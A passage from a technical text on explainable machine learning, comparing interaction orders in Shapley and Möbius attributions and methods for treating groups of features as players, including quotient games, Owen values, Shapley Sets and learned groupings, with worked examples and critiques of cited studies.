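The fits with k = 1 and k = 2 converged slowly, while those with k = 3 and k = 4 converged clearly faster on most datasets once the budget was large enough. Pelegrina and colleagues preferred k = 3 because its error fell sooner. With 14 players, the k = 3 fit has 469 unknowns and the k = 4 fit has 1,470. With 9 players, the k = 4 fit has 255 unknowns, so determining them takes about half of the 512 coalitions.

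They conclude that pairs are not enough to model how features act together. That may be true of these games, but errors in Shapley values are weak evidence for it. Shapley values depend only on Fourier coefficients of odd order, so pair terms can improve the estimates only by removing noise caused by an uneven sample. In the three-word example, adding pairs raises the best R² from 0.13 to 0.87 without changing any exact Shapley value. The experiments also began by evaluating every coalition that keeps or removes one or two players. These coalitions come in complementary pairs, so pair terms had even less noise to remove.

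In Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP experiments, adding triples brought only modest gains in games with 60 or more players. A full third-order fit for the largest game, with 101 players, has 171,801 unknowns, so the budget of at most 20,000 evaluations allowed only a small selection of triples.

These results may therefore be a good reason to skip from order 1 to order 3 when the goal is to estimate Shapley values, but not when it is to predict masked outputs.

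### Interaction order in tabular models

To justify low orders, Pelegrina and colleagues cite Bordt and von Luxburg as showing that higher-order interactions "barely exist" in explanations of single predictions. The cited results are much more mixed. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of the Möbius coefficients, weighted by their absolute size:

average order = Σ_S |S|·|m(S)| / Σ_S |m(S)|

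They averaged the numerator and the denominator over many data points before dividing. For the single phrase in the example, the formula gives 41/20 = 2.05.

They applied the measure to four types of model on four datasets with 4 to 10 columns, and published the averages as a plot without listing the values. The results differed greatly by model type:

- **Generalized additive models** had no interactions, because the researchers trained them without any.
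- **Gradient-boosted trees** fell between the additive models and a function made entirely of high-order interactions.
- **Random forests** relied on very high orders in the income-prediction example that the paper discusses in detail.
- **k-nearest-neighbor classifiers**, which predict from the most similar training examples, also had a very high average order.

The nearest-neighbor classifiers tended to be less accurate than the additive models, so a high interaction order is not a sign of a better model.

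This measure can give a high average order even when pairs predict almost everything. A three-way AND has an average order of 3, although pairs reach an R² of 0.86. A three-way parity has an average order of only 2 if the constant counts as a coefficient of order 0, although pairs explain nothing. The measure also uses absolute sizes, so many tiny high-order coefficients can raise it substantially. Squaring the coefficients makes small ones matter much less.

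One of the paper's tables lists coefficients for a nearest-neighbor prediction about commuting time. With all 133,549 training rows as background samples, the largest effect of a single column was 0.25 and the largest effect of a pair was 0.07. The coefficient for all ten columns together was −0.0002.

Errors in the values also raise the average order, because higher-order Möbius coefficients accumulate more error. With ten columns, independent errors of equal size would alone produce an average order of about 5.9. In the commuting example, one triple had a coefficient of −0.027 with 500 background rows, −0.014 with 5,000 and −0.008 with all of them, so using only 500 rows would have overestimated this interaction more than threefold.

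Bordt and von Luxburg also tested a checkerboard function, whose output switches between 0 and 1 from one square to the next. They could estimate a three-column checkerboard precisely with enough background samples. With seven columns, they could detect the interaction reliably but not measure it precisely with a realistic number of samples. Too few samples also produced lower-order effects that do not exist.

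The checkerboard is a parity function of its inputs, but its value function is closer to an AND, because masking any one of its columns and averaging over background rows gives about one half, whatever the other columns contain. The masking rule therefore helps determine how much a low-order explanation can capture.

These points explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Different models have different interaction orders, but the three groups also measured different quantities: variance over random masks, error in Shapley values, and the absolute size of Möbius coefficients.

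### Evidence from larger language models

Two 2026 studies measured interactions by order in language models larger than the one in the SPEX experiments. Both used AND interactions, which are Möbius coefficients, and OR interactions, which count when at least one member of the set is present.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared open models, mostly with 7 to 15 billion parameters, on financial and general text. Interactions that two models shared for the same prompt tended to be low-order and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. Interactions found in only one model were higher-order, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled.

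Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while fine-tuning models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The interactions that survived were mostly low-order, while those that disappeared early in training or emerged late were mostly high-order and tended to cancel out. Predictions from the surviving interactions alone had a lower test loss than predictions from the removed ones alone.

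Both groups interpret cancelling high-order interactions as noise. If they are right, a low-order explanation of the intact input loses less than the total strength of the missing interactions suggests. But cancellation alone is not good evidence of noise. In the three-word example, the coefficients add up to 4 and their absolute values add up to 20, so most of the total strength cancels, but that cancellation is how the double negative works. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because a pattern found in only one model is less likely to reflect the language.

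Neither set of results can be converted into R² by order, because both studies report the total strength of interactions, and an OR among three words counts as one third-order interaction even though it consists of seven Möbius coefficients of orders 1 to 3. For a new model or task, it is safer to measure the loss from limiting the order directly.

### Comparing orders on held-out masks

The comparison needs only one set of evaluations:

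1. Draw masks uniformly at random and set some aside for testing, for example 1,000 out of 6,000.
2. Fit orders 1, 2 and 3 to the remaining masks, leaving out any order with more coefficients than evaluations.
3. Compute R² for each fit on the same test masks.
4. Choose the lowest order after which R² barely improves.

One can check whether a small improvement is real by taking the difference between the two fits' squared errors on each test mask and averaging these differences. An average smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Even a real gain may not justify the many extra scores it requires.

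Pelegrina and colleagues suggest a similar "elbow" rule, fitting several orders to one sample and stopping where the gain becomes small. They note that the fit must improve as k increases. This is true of the error on the masks used for fitting, because a higher-order fit can set its extra coefficients to zero and reproduce the lower-order one. But least squares will use the extra coefficients whenever they reduce this training error, even if they only match chance patterns in the sample, so training error is a poor guide for choosing the order.

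A standard approximation shows how large the difference can be. Let r be the share of variance above order k, p the number of coefficients including the constant, and m the number of evaluations. If the missing higher-order effects act like random noise, then, as fractions of the total variance,

training error ≈ r·(1 − p/m)

held-out error ≈ r / (1 − p/m)

The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical input of 30 sentences with the same variance shares as the short HotpotQA inputs.

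| Order | Coefficients | Best possible R² | Training R², 5,000 evaluations | Held-out R², 5,000 evaluations | Held-out R², 20,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 466 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 4,526 | 0.77 | 0.98 | −1.43 | 0.70 |

With 5,000 evaluations, the third-order fit matches its training masks almost perfectly but is useless for predicting new ones. It has barely more evaluations than coefficients, so small chance variations in the sample cause large errors in the scores. Order 3 becomes the better choice only above about 11,200 evaluations, so the right order depends on the budget as well as the model.

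A ridge penalty makes the failure less severe by shrinking coefficients that the data cannot determine, but it does not supply the missing information. In the SPEX experiments, the smallest budget for inputs of 12 to 36 features was 1,344 evaluations, which is fewer than the 1,350 scores in a third-order fit for 20 words. Kang and colleagues report that third- and fourth-order fits often had too few samples at this scale.

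Uniform test masks remove about half of the input, so errors on them give little information about a fit's accuracy on the intact text. It is therefore worth also comparing each fit's prediction for the intact input with the true value, and testing some masks that remove only a few players. Faith-Shap matches the true value for the intact input by design, so only the second check is informative for it.

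R² can stay flat as the order rises even when much of the function is still unexplained. For the three-way parity, R² is 0 at orders 1 and 2 but reaches 1 at order 3, so stopping at the first small gain would miss the whole function. If R² levels off at 0.6, random noise is usually not the reason, because most models return the same value each time they process the same masked input. With ample evaluations, the missing 40% must come from interactions above the orders tried.

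## Treating groups of features as single players

When pairwise interactions leave much of the output unexplained and the budget is too small for three-way interactions, one can group the features and keep or mask each group as a whole. The explanation can then include interactions of every order, but only between groups.

### The quotient game

Suppose n features form g groups, with every feature in exactly one group. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, use the game-theoretic term quotient game for the resulting value function. Its players are the groups, and a set A of groups has the value

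u(A) = v(all features in the groups of A)

Combining n features into g groups reduces the number of coalitions from 2^n to 2^g. The earlier limit of 12 players for 5,000 evaluations becomes a limit of 12 groups, whether the input has 50 words or 8,000.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) computed Shapley values with groups of features as the players. They explained a model that predicts car insurance claims from 23 columns, which they sorted into personal information, track record and car information. Using these three groups as players reduces the number of coalitions from about 8.4 million to eight.

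Jullum and colleagues describe a single mother of four whose personal information raised the predicted risk more than the other two groups did. They find this natural, given that she has a 27-mile commute and two children who drive. They may be right, but we can't confirm it from the group's score, because the group also contains her income, education, job and several other columns.

The quotient game is an ordinary value function with fewer players, so all the earlier conversions and fits apply to it. One can also group features and limit the interaction order at the same time. For example, putting 500 words into 50 groups cuts the number of single and pair coefficients from 125,250 to 1,275.

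### What a group coefficient contains

Say that a feature set touches a group if it contains at least one of the group's members. The Möbius coefficient of a set A of groups is then

M(A) = Σ m(T), over all feature sets T that touch every group in A and no other group

To prove this, start from u(A), which is the sum of m(T) over all feature sets T inside the groups of A. Each T touches a particular set B of groups, and T lies inside the groups of A exactly when B is a subset of A. Collecting the terms that share the same B gives

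u(A) = Σ_{B⊆A} M(B)

This has the form of a Möbius expansion, and a value function has only one such expansion, so the sums M(B) are the Möbius coefficients of the quotient game.

The coefficient of a single group includes every interaction among its members. The coefficient of two groups includes every interaction that involves both, whatever its order. If each group has five words, the two-group coefficient is the sum of 31 × 31 = 961 feature coefficients, with orders from 2 to 10.

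Grouping can therefore preserve effects that truncation loses. The earlier ten-word effect, a rise of 1, has order 10 when the words are players. If all ten words are in one group, the effect becomes part of that group's own effect. If they are spread over two groups, it becomes an interaction of exactly 1 between the two. But if each word is in a different group, the effect still has order 10, and an explanation limited to pairs of groups cannot represent it.

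Grouping loses information about which words produce an effect. An interaction of 1 between two groups could come from all ten words or from a single pair. The 961 coefficients can also cancel, so a group interaction near zero doesn't show that the words in one group act independently of those in the other. Truncation, by contrast, shows which words a low-order effect belongs to but has no separate term for a high-order effect.

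### Three groupings of the example

The three words can form two groups in three ways. The table lists the Möbius coefficients and Shapley values of each quotient game, along with the sums of the single-word Shapley values (1.5, 1 and 1.5) within each group.

| Groups | Coefficient of each group | Interaction | Shapley values | Summed word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {never, fails} and {impress} | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
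| {never} and {fails, impress} | −1 and −2 | 7 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| {never, impress} and {fails} | −2 and −2 | 8 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

The group "never fails" has a coefficient of −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. Its interaction with "impress" is −3 − 2 + 6 = 1, so the two groups appear to act almost separately, although all three effects in that sum are larger in magnitude.

The second grouping treats the phrase as "never" applied to "fails to impress". Each group alone is negative, and the interaction of 4 − 3 + 6 = 7 makes the combined phrase positive. Both descriptions are correct and reproduce the intact phrase's value of 4. The size of an interaction therefore depends on how the features are grouped, a choice discussed in the next section.

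Neither quotient game predicts what happens when a mask splits a group. The first contains the values 0, 1, 2 and 4 but omits "never impress", which scores −2. The 97% order-1 share reported earlier for this grouping therefore describes only four of the eight original coalitions.

### Why adding up word scores gives a different answer

In the first row of the table, adding up the word scores ranks "never fails" above "impress", while the quotient game ranks them the other way around. The two methods split the triple's coefficient of 6 differently. Adding up the word scores gives "never fails" 4 and "impress" 2, because each of the three words gets an equal share, whereas the quotient game gives each of the two groups 3.

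In general, for any group,

summed score − quotient-game score = Σ m(T) · (t/|T| − 1/b)

Here T runs over all feature sets that include at least one member of the group, t is the number of T's members in the group, and b is the number of groups that have members in T. A set inside one group contributes nothing to the difference. Neither does a pair that spans two groups, because both calculations split it in half. Only sets of three or more features that span at least two groups can cause a difference, and only if they have more members in one of those groups than in another.

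The two calculations therefore agree for every possible grouping when the value function has no interactions above order 2. Jullum and colleagues prove that they also agree when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. In that case the groups do not interact, and each group's score is its own value minus v(∅).

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) forms its groups so that this holds. For a model that computes x_1 + 2x_2x_3 on independent columns with mean zero, an input with all three values equal to 1 has individual Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1. The method groups the second and third columns, which gives scores of 1 and 2. In the three-word example, though, every pair of words interacts, so all three would form one group with a score of 4.

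Correlated columns can make the two calculations differ even if the model contains no high-order interactions. This happens with conditional masking, where the replacement values follow the correlations and can create interactions that the model lacks. Marginal masking doesn't create such interactions, because it ignores the kept columns when it fills in the others.

Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example in which a model multiplies columns 2 and 3 and ignores column 1. All columns average zero, column 1 is correlated with column 2, and column 3 is independent of both. Let p be the product x_2x_3, and let e be the same product with x_2 replaced by its expected value given column 1. Under conditional masking, keeping columns 1 and 3 gives e, because column 1 helps predict the missing column 2. Keeping columns 2 and 3 gives p, and adding column 1 to them changes nothing. The Möbius coefficients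 are therefore

m(13) = e, m(23) = p, m(123) = −e

When columns 1 and 2 form a group, their individual scores add up to p/2 − e/6, but the quotient game gives the group p/2. By the formula above, the difference comes from the triple interaction, which exists only because of the masking rule. Under marginal masking there is no triple interaction, and both calculations give p/2.

Jullum and colleagues compared the two calculations on ten simulated columns, using conditional masking. For linear models, the difference grew with the correlation between columns. Adding products of columns from different groups did not increase it. The difference was larger with three groups than with five, which makes sense because larger groups allow more uneven splits.

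One result does not fit the formula. A model made of cosines and more complicated functions of column pairs showed a large difference between the two methods even when all columns were independent. Such a model has no interactions above order 2, so the exact difference is zero. The simulation estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws, and the reported difference may come from sampling error or a mistake in the calculation. It is not good evidence that pair interactions between groups make the two methods disagree.

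### The Owen value

The quotient game gives one score per group. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also gives scores for individual features. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it as a division at two levels. The Shapley value of the quotient game first divides the output among the groups. Each group's share is then divided among its members, again by a Shapley value.

Equivalently, the Owen value averages a feature's contributions over joining orders, as the Shapley value does, but uses only orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. Grouping "never" and "fails" leaves four of the six orders. The contributions of "never" in these orders are −1, 3, −4 and 6, so its Owen value is 1. The Owen values are 0.5 for "fails" and 2.5 for "impress".

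The Möbius coefficients give the same result more directly. One splits each coefficient equally among the groups that its set touches, and then splits each group's part equally among the set's members in that group:

Ow(i) = Σ_{T∋i} m(T) / (b·t)

As before, b is the number of groups with at least one member in T, and t is the number of T's members in i's group. For "never", this is −1 + 4/2 − 3/2 + 6/4 = 1. The triple's 6 is split into 3 for "impress" and 1.5 for each of the other two words.

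The scores for "never" and "fails" add up to 1.5, which is their score as a group in the quotient game. This equality is called the quotient game property. Ordinary Shapley values do not have this property, which is why they added up to 2.5.

Owen derived the value from axioms that resemble Shapley's. According to *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), these axioms include separate symmetry conditions for features within a group and for whole groups. Two groups that are interchangeable in the quotient game must receive the same total, even if one contains two words and the other 20.

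### The cost of scores within groups

Computing the Owen value requires evaluating every coalition in which at most one group is split. For 50 words in ten groups of five, there are 1,024 coalitions with no split group and 10 × 30 × 512 = 153,600 with exactly one, or 154,624 in total. This is a tiny fraction of the 2^50 coalitions that the Shapley value requires, but far more than a budget of 5,000 allows. Dividing the 50 words into seven groups of seven or eight requires the fewest evaluations, but that is still about 65,000. For 20 words in five groups of four, 1,152 evaluations are enough.

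Looking inside one group at a time takes fewer evaluations. If a 50-word review has eight groups and one of them contains five words, computing the Owen values of those five words takes 2^7 × 2^5 = 4,096 evaluations.

When the exact calculation takes too much computation, it can be estimated by sampling. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) do this with marginal masking in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*. For each draw, they randomly choose which other groups to keep, which members of the feature's own group to keep, and one background row to fill in the rest. They run the model with and without the feature and average the difference over many draws. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

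Drawing a coalition and a background row together avoids running the model on the whole background sample for every coalition. With 1,000 coalitions and 1,000 background rows, using every row for each coalition takes a million model runs for each side of the difference. Drawing one new row with each coalition takes only a thousand, and the error still shrinks at the same rate.

The two-step Shapley value, which Yoshio Kamijo proposed in 2009, avoids most of the split coalitions. It first computes Shapley values within each group while everything outside the group is masked. It then divides the difference between the group's score in the quotient game and the group's own value equally among the members. In the example, "never" and "fails" score 1 and 0 within their group. The group's own value is 1 and its quotient-game score is 1.5, so each word receives another 0.25, for final scores of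 1.25 and 0.25.

For 50 words in ten groups of five, this takes only 1,324 evaluations. However, a word with no influence still receives an equal share of the difference, and the method doesn't measure how context outside the group changes the roles of its members.

### Banzhaf versions and a comparison

The Banzhaf-Owen value gives equal weight to every set of other groups and to every set of other members within the feature's own group. In the example it agrees with the Owen value because there are only two groups and neither has more than two members. With more groups or a larger group, the two values differ. If all three words form one group, the Banzhaf-Owen values are the ordinary Banzhaf values of 1, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5, although the group's value is 4.

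A third version, the symmetric Banzhaf value, uses Banzhaf weights between groups and Shapley weights within them. The members' scores add up to their group's Banzhaf value in the quotient game, but the group scores do not necessarily add up to the output.

The table compares the methods, with evaluation counts for 50 words in ten groups of five.

| Method | Scores add up to the output | Members add up to the group's quotient-game score | A feature without influence scores zero | Evaluations |
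|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, summed by group | yes | no | yes | about 10^15 |
| Shapley values of the quotient game | yes | no member scores | no member scores | 1,024 |
| Owen | yes | yes | yes | 154,624 |
| Two-step Shapley | yes | yes | no | 1,324 |
| Banzhaf-Owen | no | no | yes | 154,624 |
| Symmetric Banzhaf | no | yes | yes | 154,624 |

The quotient game is the obvious choice when only group scores are needed. Summing the members' Shapley values takes far more computation and measures something different, which is how much credit the members would get if each acted as a separate player. The Owen value is worth the extra computation when one needs scores for both groups and individual features, and wants the feature scores in each group to add up to the group's score.

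### Stability under correlated features

Correlated columns can also give two models very different feature scores even when their predictions are nearly the same. If two columns are almost copies of each other, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. Marginal masking exposes this difference because it replaces one column while keeping the other, which creates combinations that hardly ever occur in the data. The models can disagree on these combinations even if they agree on all realistic inputs.

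Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, with conditional masking, the difference between two models' Shapley values for a feature is never larger than the difference between their predictions, when both are measured by root mean square over the data. There may be no such limit with marginal masking if the features are dependent.

Grouping restores the limit if the groups are independent. Knowing the kept groups then gives no information about the masked ones, so conditional and marginal masking fill in the same values on average. The two quotient games are identical, and the guarantee for conditional masking carries over to marginal masking. The same holds for each group's summed scores under any method with the quotient game property, but it does not generally hold for the scores of individual features inside a group.

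In one experiment, columns 1 and 2 were noisy versions of the same hidden quantity, column 3 was independent, and the target was 3x_2x_3 plus a little noise. Two kinds of boosted-tree model fit the target about equally well, and their predictions differed by 0.09. Their marginal Shapley values differed by 0.181 for column 1 and 0.186 for column 2. Treating the two columns as a single player reduced the difference to 0.052.

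A second experiment trained five models of one kind on data with slightly different noise and compared each with the true function.

| Quantity compared with the true function | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Score of column 1 | 0.067 | 0.674 |
| Score of column 2 | 0.075 | 0.682 |
| Score of columns 1 and 2 as a group | 0.027 | 0.044 |

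All five models predicted well, but the individual scores differed by up to about half the typical size of the output.

The effect was weaker on real data. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two models to predict credit card defaults from 20 columns and merged the columns step by step, starting with the most strongly dependent ones. With 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups, the total difference in group scores was smaller than the total difference in individual scores. With six groups, the group total was about equal to the difference in predictions. These groups were weakly dependent rather than independent, so the theorem did not strictly apply.

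Grouping also changed the ranking of features. The customer's credit limit ranked above each of the six columns of past bill amounts, but below the six as a group. The bill columns contain similar information, so each column's score was only a small part of their joint contribution.

Grouping can make scores more stable but also hide real differences between models. In the first experiment, one model ignored column 1 and the other relied on it heavily. The individual scores showed this difference, but the group score did not. Someone who wants to know what kind of information drives the predictions may still prefer the group score. An auditor who needs to know whether the model uses a particular column needs a separate score for that column.

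### The case for groups in credit scoring

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) argue in *Why Groups Matter* that group scores should follow rules that people in finance take for granted. One rule is that rewriting information in another form should not change its importance. For example, a lender can record the same information about late payments as the number under three months and the number over three months, or as the total and the number over three months.

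In one example, adding up Shapley values gives late payments a score of about 1/2 in the first version and 2/3 in the second, although the predictions are identical. The quotient game gives 1/2 in both. It sets a group's columns either all to their actual values or all to a baseline, so reversibly rewriting the columns within a group doesn't change any group's score.

A second rule is that more late payments should not lower the group's score when they raise the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues test this with

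risk = σ(−10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 − 10x_3)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first two columns describe late payments, and the baseline is zero for all columns. Raising x_1 from 2 to 4, with the other columns at 2, lowers the summed Shapley values of the two late-payment columns from 1.33 to 1.16. The quotient-game score stays at about 1.

The earlier formula explains this result. For the first applicant, the coefficient of all three columns together is about 2. Summing gives the late-payment group two thirds of it instead of half, which adds 0.33 to the group's score. For the second applicant, the coefficient is about 1, so summing adds only 0.17. The group's score falls because this extra amount shrinks, even though the late payments are worse.

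If the model's risk never falls as x_1 rises, then in the quotient game a higher x_1 cannot lower the value of any coalition that contains its group. It does not affect other coalitions, so the group's score cannot fall. Chen and colleagues also found a violation with a model trained on real credit data. When a 30-day delay became a 60-day delay, the summed Shapley values for late payments fell, as did the group totals from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients between the baseline and the input. The total of the Owen values did not fall.

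These examples are a strong argument against summing individual scores to measure a group. Chen and colleagues limit the argument to features that describe the same characteristic, and the examples do not show that every explanation needs groups. Late payments and income have different units, so nobody would normally rewrite one in terms of the other. There is also no reason to expect one more late payment to raise the score of a group that contains both.

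Another objection is that a player's score depends on how the other players are grouped. "Never" has a Shapley value of 1.5 when all three words are separate players, but 2.5 when "fails" and "impress" form a group. The value rises only because "never" receives half of the triple's coefficient instead of a third. An analyst could therefore make one factor look more or less important by merging or splitting the others.

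This matters in lending, because US rules require lenders to tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. If a factor's rank changes from one grouping to another, the explanation should report that.

### Detecting interactions hidden inside a group

A simple way to check whether the members of a group act separately is to mask each one alone while keeping everything else. If they do, the resulting drops in the output will add up to the drop from masking the whole group.

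For "never fails", masking either word alone lowers the value from 4 to −2, a drop of 6, but masking both lowers it only to 2, a drop of 2. The separate drops add up to 12, which is 10 more than the joint drop. This difference is the interaction between the two words in the intact phrase, a strong effect that the group's score does not show.

For a 50-word review, the check takes one evaluation per word and one per group, at most 100 in total. It can miss interactions that appear only when other words are masked, and in groups of three or more, opposite effects can cancel, so a small discrepancy does not prove that a group's members act separately. A large discrepancy is a good reason to split the group or compute Owen values for its members.

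## Forming groups in text, images and tables

Grouping features hides the interactions within each group, so the right grouping depends on the purpose of the explanation. Putting features that interact strongly in the same group helps predict masked outputs from few coefficients, but finding out which words act together requires keeping those words in separate groups. Most methods start from natural units such as sentences, image regions or sets of related columns, because readers understand these units and they can be found without running the model.

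The table shows typical numbers of players for a 500-word text and for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers.

| Input | Player | Players | Single and pair coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | word | 500 | 125,250 |
| Text | phrase of about 5 words | 100 | 5,050 |
| Text | sentence of about 20 words | 25 | 325 |
| Text | paragraph of about 100 words | 5 | 15 |
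| Image | pixel | 50,176 | 1.26 billion |
| Image | patch of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | 19,306 |
| Image | segment | 20 to 200 | 210 to 20,100 |

With a budget of 5,000 evaluations, sentences allow about 15 evaluations per coefficient, while phrases already have slightly more coefficients than evaluations.

### Text

Language models process text as tokens, which make poor players because a tokenizer may split a rare word into several pieces, and masking one piece leaves a meaningless fragment. Using whole words as players avoids this problem and is the best choice for short texts in which negation matters.

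Grouping words into phrases requires a rule for where each phrase ends. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a grammatical parser, which arranges each sentence as a tree with the main word at the root. Each branch of up to ten tokens becomes a phrase, and the program splits longer branches in the same way. It then merges leftover fragments with their neighbors, for example "to" with "the store".

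Sentences work well as groups because removing one usually leaves grammatical text. In question answering, the input often consists of separate retrieved documents or passages, which are natural players. Ten passages have 1,024 coalitions, so a budget of 5,000 evaluations covers all of them.

Never masking some parts of the text also reduces the number of players. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let users exclude punctuation, common function words ("stop words") and the fixed wording of a prompt template. Zhang and colleagues treat only a sample of the words in a prompt as players.

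Excluding stop words is risky because many standard lists contain "not" and "never". If "never" is always present in the three-word example, "fails" raises the score from −1 to 1 and "impress" lowers it to −2. The explanation would then show "fails" as praise and "impress" as criticism, and would give no score to "never", which is responsible for both results.

### Images

A regular grid is the simplest way to divide an image, and it makes explanations of different images easy to compare. But it ignores the content, so one patch may contain part of a dog and part of the lawn.

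Superpixels are connected regions of similar color. LIME finds them with a segmentation algorithm before it runs the model, then scores each region. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, point out that LIME cannot correct a bad segmentation afterwards. Their experiments gave LIME five evaluations per segment, which is enough to score single segments but not all pairs. They also tried Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects. It improved on the usual algorithm but was much slower.

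Object segments are easy to describe ("the dog", "the ball"), but using them assumes that the model divides the image as people do. If a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, a single background segment will show this, but if it relies on the shape of the ears, a segment for the whole dog will not separate them from the rest of the animal.

### Tables

Columns that describe the same thing are the clearest candidates for a group. Besides late payments in credit scoring, Chen and colleagues give the examples of past car accidents, counted separately by severity, and an account's daily transaction counts over several days.

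The columns of a one-hot encoding should also form one group. This encoding turns a categorical variable such as "city" into one column per city, with a 1 for the customer's city and 0 for the others. Masking these columns separately can produce a customer who lives in two cities or in none. Grouping them reduces the number of evaluations too. A table with eight numerical variables and four categorical variables of ten values each has 48 encoded columns but only 12 variables, few enough to evaluate every coalition.

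A third option is to cluster correlated columns, which can make scores more stable, as the credit-default experiment showed. But correlation is a property of the data and is a poor guide to interactions in the model. The model may multiply two independent columns, so that they can interact strongly, or add two highly correlated ones, so that they don't interact.

### What happens when a mask removes a large group

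Random masks vary more in size when the players are groups. If each word of a 50-word review is kept with probability one half, the number of words kept has a standard deviation of 3.5. If the words are instead kept or removed in ten groups of five, the standard deviation rises to 7.9. One mask in 1,024 then removes the entire text, which almost never happens when each word is a separate player.

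The output on such inputs may reflect the placeholder more than the missing content. A large gray rectangle in a photograph is a visible object too, and a paragraph that begins with "She" makes little sense once the sentence that names her is removed. For generated text, the probability of the original answer can fall sharply when the remaining input no longer supports it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues mask at most three units at a time, which keeps the input close to the original, so their scores contain little or no information about what happens when more units are masked. They also tried replacing masked words with plausible words from BERT, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

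Grouping can also make masked inputs more realistic. When a method replaces correlated columns with values from background rows, taking the whole group's values from one row preserves the relations among its columns. For any kind of input, one can repeat a few evaluations with a second masking rule, such as blurring image regions instead of graying them out. A group score that changes a lot depends too much on the replacement to be trusted.

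### Shapley Sets: splitting where features do not interact

The groupings so far use only the input or the data. Shapley Sets, the method by Sivill and Flach introduced in the last section, runs the model to find groups that do not interact with each other. It adapts an algorithm from numerical optimization, where splitting a large problem into independent parts makes it easier to solve.

The central step tests whether two sets of features, G and R, interact. With v measured relative to the fully masked input, they do if

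|v(G ∪ R) − v(G) − v(R)| > ε

where ε is a threshold chosen by the user. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put the first feature in G and all the others in R.
2. Test G against R. If they do not interact, G is a finished group, and the next feature starts a new one.
3. If they do interact, split R into halves and test G against each half. Keep halving any part that interacts with G until single features remain, and add those features to G.
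4. Test the enlarged G against the features that are left, because its new members may have interactions of their own.

The number of tests grows on the order of n·log n. 50 features need a few hundred tests, each with up to three evaluations. Once the groups are known, scoring them takes one evaluation per group.

In the three-word example, the first test compares "never" with the other two words and gives 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Testing the words separately gives 4 for "fails" and −3 for "impress". The result depends on the threshold:

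| Threshold ε | Groups | Sum of group scores |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | {never, fails, impress} | 4 |
| between 3 and 4 | {never, fails} and {impress} | 3 |
| above 4 | each word alone | −1 |

The phrase has a value of 4, so the gap between 4 and the sum shows how much interaction the grouping has ignored.

The test can also miss interactions that cancel. If "never" had an interaction of 3 with one word and −3 with another, and there were no triple effect, the first test would give zero and the search would stop. For tables, Sivill and Flach reduce this risk by drawing random rows from the data for the tests, so their groups describe the model in general. A single text has no such rows, so the tests would have to use masked versions of it.

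In a first experiment, Sivill and Flach built three functions of seven independent columns, using products, fractions, sines and sign functions. Shapley Sets found the correct groups for all three, with an average error of 0 over 100 inputs. Ordinary Shapley values had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540. The recovery of the groups is a more useful result than this error comparison, which is unfair to Shapley values. The comparison counts a group's whole value as the correct score for each member, while Shapley values divide that value among the members.

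A second experiment added an exact copy of one column to the data. Under conditional masking, the error of the Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150 because some of the other columns' attribution shifted to the copy. The error of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074 because Shapley Sets grouped the copy with the original.

On three real datasets, Sivill and Flach masked the feature or group with the highest score and measured how close the prediction came to the baseline. They report that Shapley Sets came closest on all three. But on the diabetes data, their table lists a distance of 0.010 for Tree SHAP, a fast Shapley method for decision trees, and 0.050 for the better version of Shapley Sets. The 0.010 may be a misprint. The test also favors Shapley Sets, because masking a whole group removes more information than masking one column.

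The method suits tables and models that are close to a sum of separate parts. If all the features interact, as in x_1x_2x_3, it returns a single group, which explains nothing. Language models are probably close to this case, since even short HotpotQA inputs had many interactions among sentences. Even for tables, Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied a lot under conditional masking with their usual rule for setting ε.

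### Learned groups

A model can also learn to form its own groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) turns any differentiable model into one that bases its predictions on groups of features. Training adjusts the groups together with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label them.

You et al. prove a lower bound on the error of models that assign a separate contribution to each feature, whereas group-based models can reach zero error. In the three-word example, the best sum of separate word effects has an R² of only 0.13, but a model that scores "never fails impress" as one group can match every value. Putting the whole input in one group makes zero error easy to reach, so the harder task is to keep the groups small enough to be informative.

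Sum-of-Parts outperformed other models with built-in attributions on image and language tasks, and You and colleagues also used its groups to debug models and study cosmological data. But it explains the new model that results from the training, so it cannot explain an existing model, especially one behind a paid interface.

### Refining groups in stages

Coarse groups take fewer evaluations than small ones but give less detail. Several methods therefore score coarse groups first and split only the important ones.

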